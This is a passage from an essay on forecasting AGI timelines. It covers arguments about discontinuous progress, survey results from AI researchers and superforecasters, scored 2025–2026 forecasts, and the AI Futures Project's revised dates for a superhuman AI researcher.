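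Another argument is that smooth technical progress might suddenly pay off when it reaches some threshold. AI Impacts imagines that guns become a hundred times more useful if their bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed early. Bullet speed might jump without a jump in value for money, because the first fast guns would be extremely expensive. An early AGI could similarly have impressive abilities at a price few users would pay. This reply assumes that people know where the threshold is, as the manufacturers do in the example, but they may not know it for AGI.

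The review also predates most of AI Impacts' count of past jumps. In 2018 AI Impacts had verified only about five discontinuities of more than ten years, a small fraction of what it later found. The review's low base rate therefore deserves less weight than its answers to the particular arguments.

The evidence has changed most for the intelligence explosion argument, in which AI improves AI and each round of improvement comes faster than the last. AI Impacts answered that feedback loops are common and very rarely become powerful enough to dominate the world, and asked for quantitative evidence that this one would be different. METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic provides a little such evidence, but it doesn't establish whether each further speed-up will come sooner than the last. AI Impacts also noted that even a very fast loop would not strictly count as a discontinuity, because each step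 would be only slightly quicker than the one before.

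## What experts expect and how forecasts have fared

In a 2025 survey, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked AI researchers how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI. Of those who responded, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely", according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

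AAAI (2025) received 475 responses, 67% from academics and 19% from people in corporate research. About a fifth of respondents were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer, and slightly over 55% answered the questions about reasoning and 31% those about robots and other "embodied" AI. The 76% is probably a share of a smaller group with a particular interest in AGI. If that group was as small as the one for embodied AI, about 147 people, random error would be about seven percentage points either way, which is too little to have created the majority, but self-selection is harder to rule out.

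Leaders of AI companies sounded very different. Sam Altman wrote that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei thought AGI might arrive as early as 2026 (Fortune, 2025). According to Fortune, such predictions help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware.

The two groups disagree less about dates than they seem to, because the AAAI question is about method. A respondent who expected the missing idea within a year and one who expected it in 2080 could both answer "very unlikely". It is also unclear what counted as a current approach. AAAI prepared its report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, just as the first reasoning models came out, and respondents could reasonably disagree about whether adding more reinforcement learning counted as scaling. Many thought a bigger change would be needed. Of those who answered the questions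 on reasoning, 61.8% thought human-level reasoning would need at least 50% symbolic techniques, which work with explicit facts and rules.

Accepting the majority view changes a forecast moderately. The earlier example with breakthroughs once a decade gave a 30% chance that AI needs no further breakthrough, and a 48% chance that researchers would have all they need within five years. If the forecaster lowers the 30% to 10% and keeps the other possibilities in the same proportion, the 48% falls to about 34%.

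### How the milestone moves the date

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) when AGI would arrive. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

Both dates assume that AGI arrives this century. The institute first asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median answer in both groups was 80%. It then asked when that would happen, if it did. The experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, so the experts' overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the product of two medians may not equal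 the median of the experts' combined forecasts.

To count as AGI, a system on the market must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It may cost up to five times as much as a person, whereas Davidson required it to cost no more. Requiring success in every occupation makes the milestone much harder to reach. If there were 100 occupations and AI had an independent 99% chance of qualifying in each, it would have only a 37% chance of qualifying in all of them. In reality, success in one occupation makes success in others more likely, but a single occupation in which AI falls short could still delay the milestone by years.

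A footnote in the institute's article defines AGI differently, as AI that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition is easier to meet in that it requires the "vast majority" rather than "every", but harder in that it compares AI with "the best humans" rather than the 90th percentile, so it isn't obvious which milestone would come first.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence that wording matters, because they asked the same population about two similar milestones. They surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the second date should be no later than the first. Slow adoption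 doesn't explain the 69-year gap, because both questions concern what is possible.

These dates were also unstable. The date for tasks was 13 years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey, and the date for occupations was 48 years earlier. It would be a mistake to treat 2047 as accurate to within a few years.

### Forecasts that people can already score

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared about 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had expected. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had generally been a little too optimistic.

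| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
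| AI solves a mathematics problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | Median AI researcher in December 2024: about 2054 | 2026 |

The last row shows the biggest miss. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize, and Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026. He had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted it. Gary Marcus dismissed Schmidt's July 2025 forecast as "pure fantasy".

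Todd scored these forecasts in October 2026, which makes the record look more one-sided than it may turn out to be. Progress can show months early that a forecast for December was too low, but nobody can be sure that one was too high until December. Todd thought his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 might prove too high. He also notes that most forecasters rightly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by then.

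Other forecasters did well over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. Todd's August 2025 forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than that median. The median forecast was about 13 points too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

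Superforecasters had also done worse than experts in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated how well language models would do on three benchmarks, and that superforecasters underestimated AI progress most. Superforecasters often start from base rates, so they may have given too much weight to slower progress in the past. This is a guess, because the scores don't show how anyone reached a forecast.

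### Trends, judgement and the right scale

Todd's approach is clearer than most. In his March 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030*, he identified four drivers of progress: bigger base models, training in reasoning, longer thinking time and software that lets models carry out multi-step tasks. He expected all four to continue until at least 2028 and extrapolated recent benchmark trends. His formal forecasts that August were quick judgements. The researchers who gave 2054 for a Millennium problem were also giving opinions, which may or may not have drawn on a trend or base rate.

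Todd gives two reasons for his errors. One is that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. For example, suppose the length of task that AI can complete used to double every seven months and now doubles every four. Over 18 months, it would grow about 6-fold on the old trend and 23-fold on the new one. A forecaster who expects a number of doublings halfway between the two would predict about 12-fold growth, about half of what would happen if the new trend holds.

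His other mistake was to think in percentage points. On the curve that benchmark scores usually follow, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. One way to allow for this is to use the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. At the end of 2024, the best FrontierMath score was 2%, a ratio of about 0.02. A year later it was 40.7%, a ratio of 0.69, so the ratio had grown 34-fold. Nine more months at that rate would multiply it by about 14, which gives a score of 91%, close to the actual 94%.

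This rough calculation is less impressive than it looks because it depends on the starting point. OpenAI announced a score of 24% for its o3 model in December 2024. If the calculation starts from that score, the ratio of right to wrong answers only about doubled in 2025, and the same method predicts 55% for September 2026. A forecaster therefore had to decide whether o3 was part of the trend or already a jump above it.

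### Predictions that came too soon

Forecasts of human-level AI have often been too early. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing to* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Most commonly, they put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and many of those dates had already passed by 2012.

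This is good evidence that confident people can be wrong about AGI by decades. It doesn't show that predictions of AGI are usually too early, because no prediction can be shown to be too late until AGI exists. Someone who said in 1970 that AGI would take 200 years might be wrong by more than Simon was, but nobody can score that forecast yet.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, is a more recent forecast that predicted faster progress than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities they could measure were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data in July, they raised this estimate to about 75%. At that pace, a development the scenario placed two years after publication would take 32 months. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule, but its revenue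 forecast was too low. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was around $65 billion.

### How much weight a slow historical rate deserves

The four drivers Todd identified in 2025 were already in use and are still working, so AI beat most of the forecasts in his table without a new paradigm. None of those forecasts was about how often AI changes method, so a sceptic can accept every result in the table and still believe that AGI needs an idea nobody has had. The Millennium forecast comes closest to testing that kind of belief, since it concerned a first achievement that experts thought was decades away, but it is a single case in a subject where AI has done unusually well.

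The errors do count against giving a slow historical pace much weight when the recent trend is clearly faster. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to the old pace and the new one, and AI then reaches a score that had a 5% chance at the old pace and a 40% chance at the new one. The weight on the old pace should fall to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40) ≈ 11%.

More surprises would lower it further only to the extent that they are separate evidence. High scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro probably reflect mostly the same improvement in reasoning, so they should count as little more than one surprise.

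### The AI Futures Project's revision

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has moved its forecasts in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put the median date for fully automated coding three to five years later than the group had in April, mainly because the group had rebuilt its model. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cites faster growth in METR's time horizon, among other reasons. Kokotajlo had also decided that AI would need to handle tasks of one year rather than three, a judgement he made because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, not one based on a trend.

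Other forecasters moved in the same directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023–2026* shows that, among the people it tracks, only Todd moved to an earlier date during 2025, while everyone who made a change between January and April 2026 moved earlier. These forecasters were probably reacting to the same news and to each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had made their forecasts independently.

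In August 2026, the group's dates moved only slightly earlier (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The November revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo, whose forecast had been the earliest, had previously given it only even odds of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

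The main new evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues concluded that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Crediting AI with 80% of the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR estimated gives nearly the same figure (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). In August, the probability of an effect this large by November was less than 4% under even the group's most aggressive model.

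The group then tried several ways of forecasting the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much AI speeds up staff, by their own estimates | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
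| Run the full model and keep only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first three methods extend recent trends, so the early dates do not depend on assuming that AI will speed up research even more. However, the methods share much of their evidence, and a good deal of it concerns Anthropic. The last method also relies on simulations that had a very low probability under the model three months earlier. When the group kept only simulations in which AI's effect had also been 1.2-fold in May, the forecast moved later.

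METR's estimate is uncertain enough to change the conclusion. If AI's share was again 80%, METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together would mean that AI caused only about a 1.3-fold acceleration. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent. They acknowledge that their modelling may contain errors but doubt that any would overturn their main conclusions.
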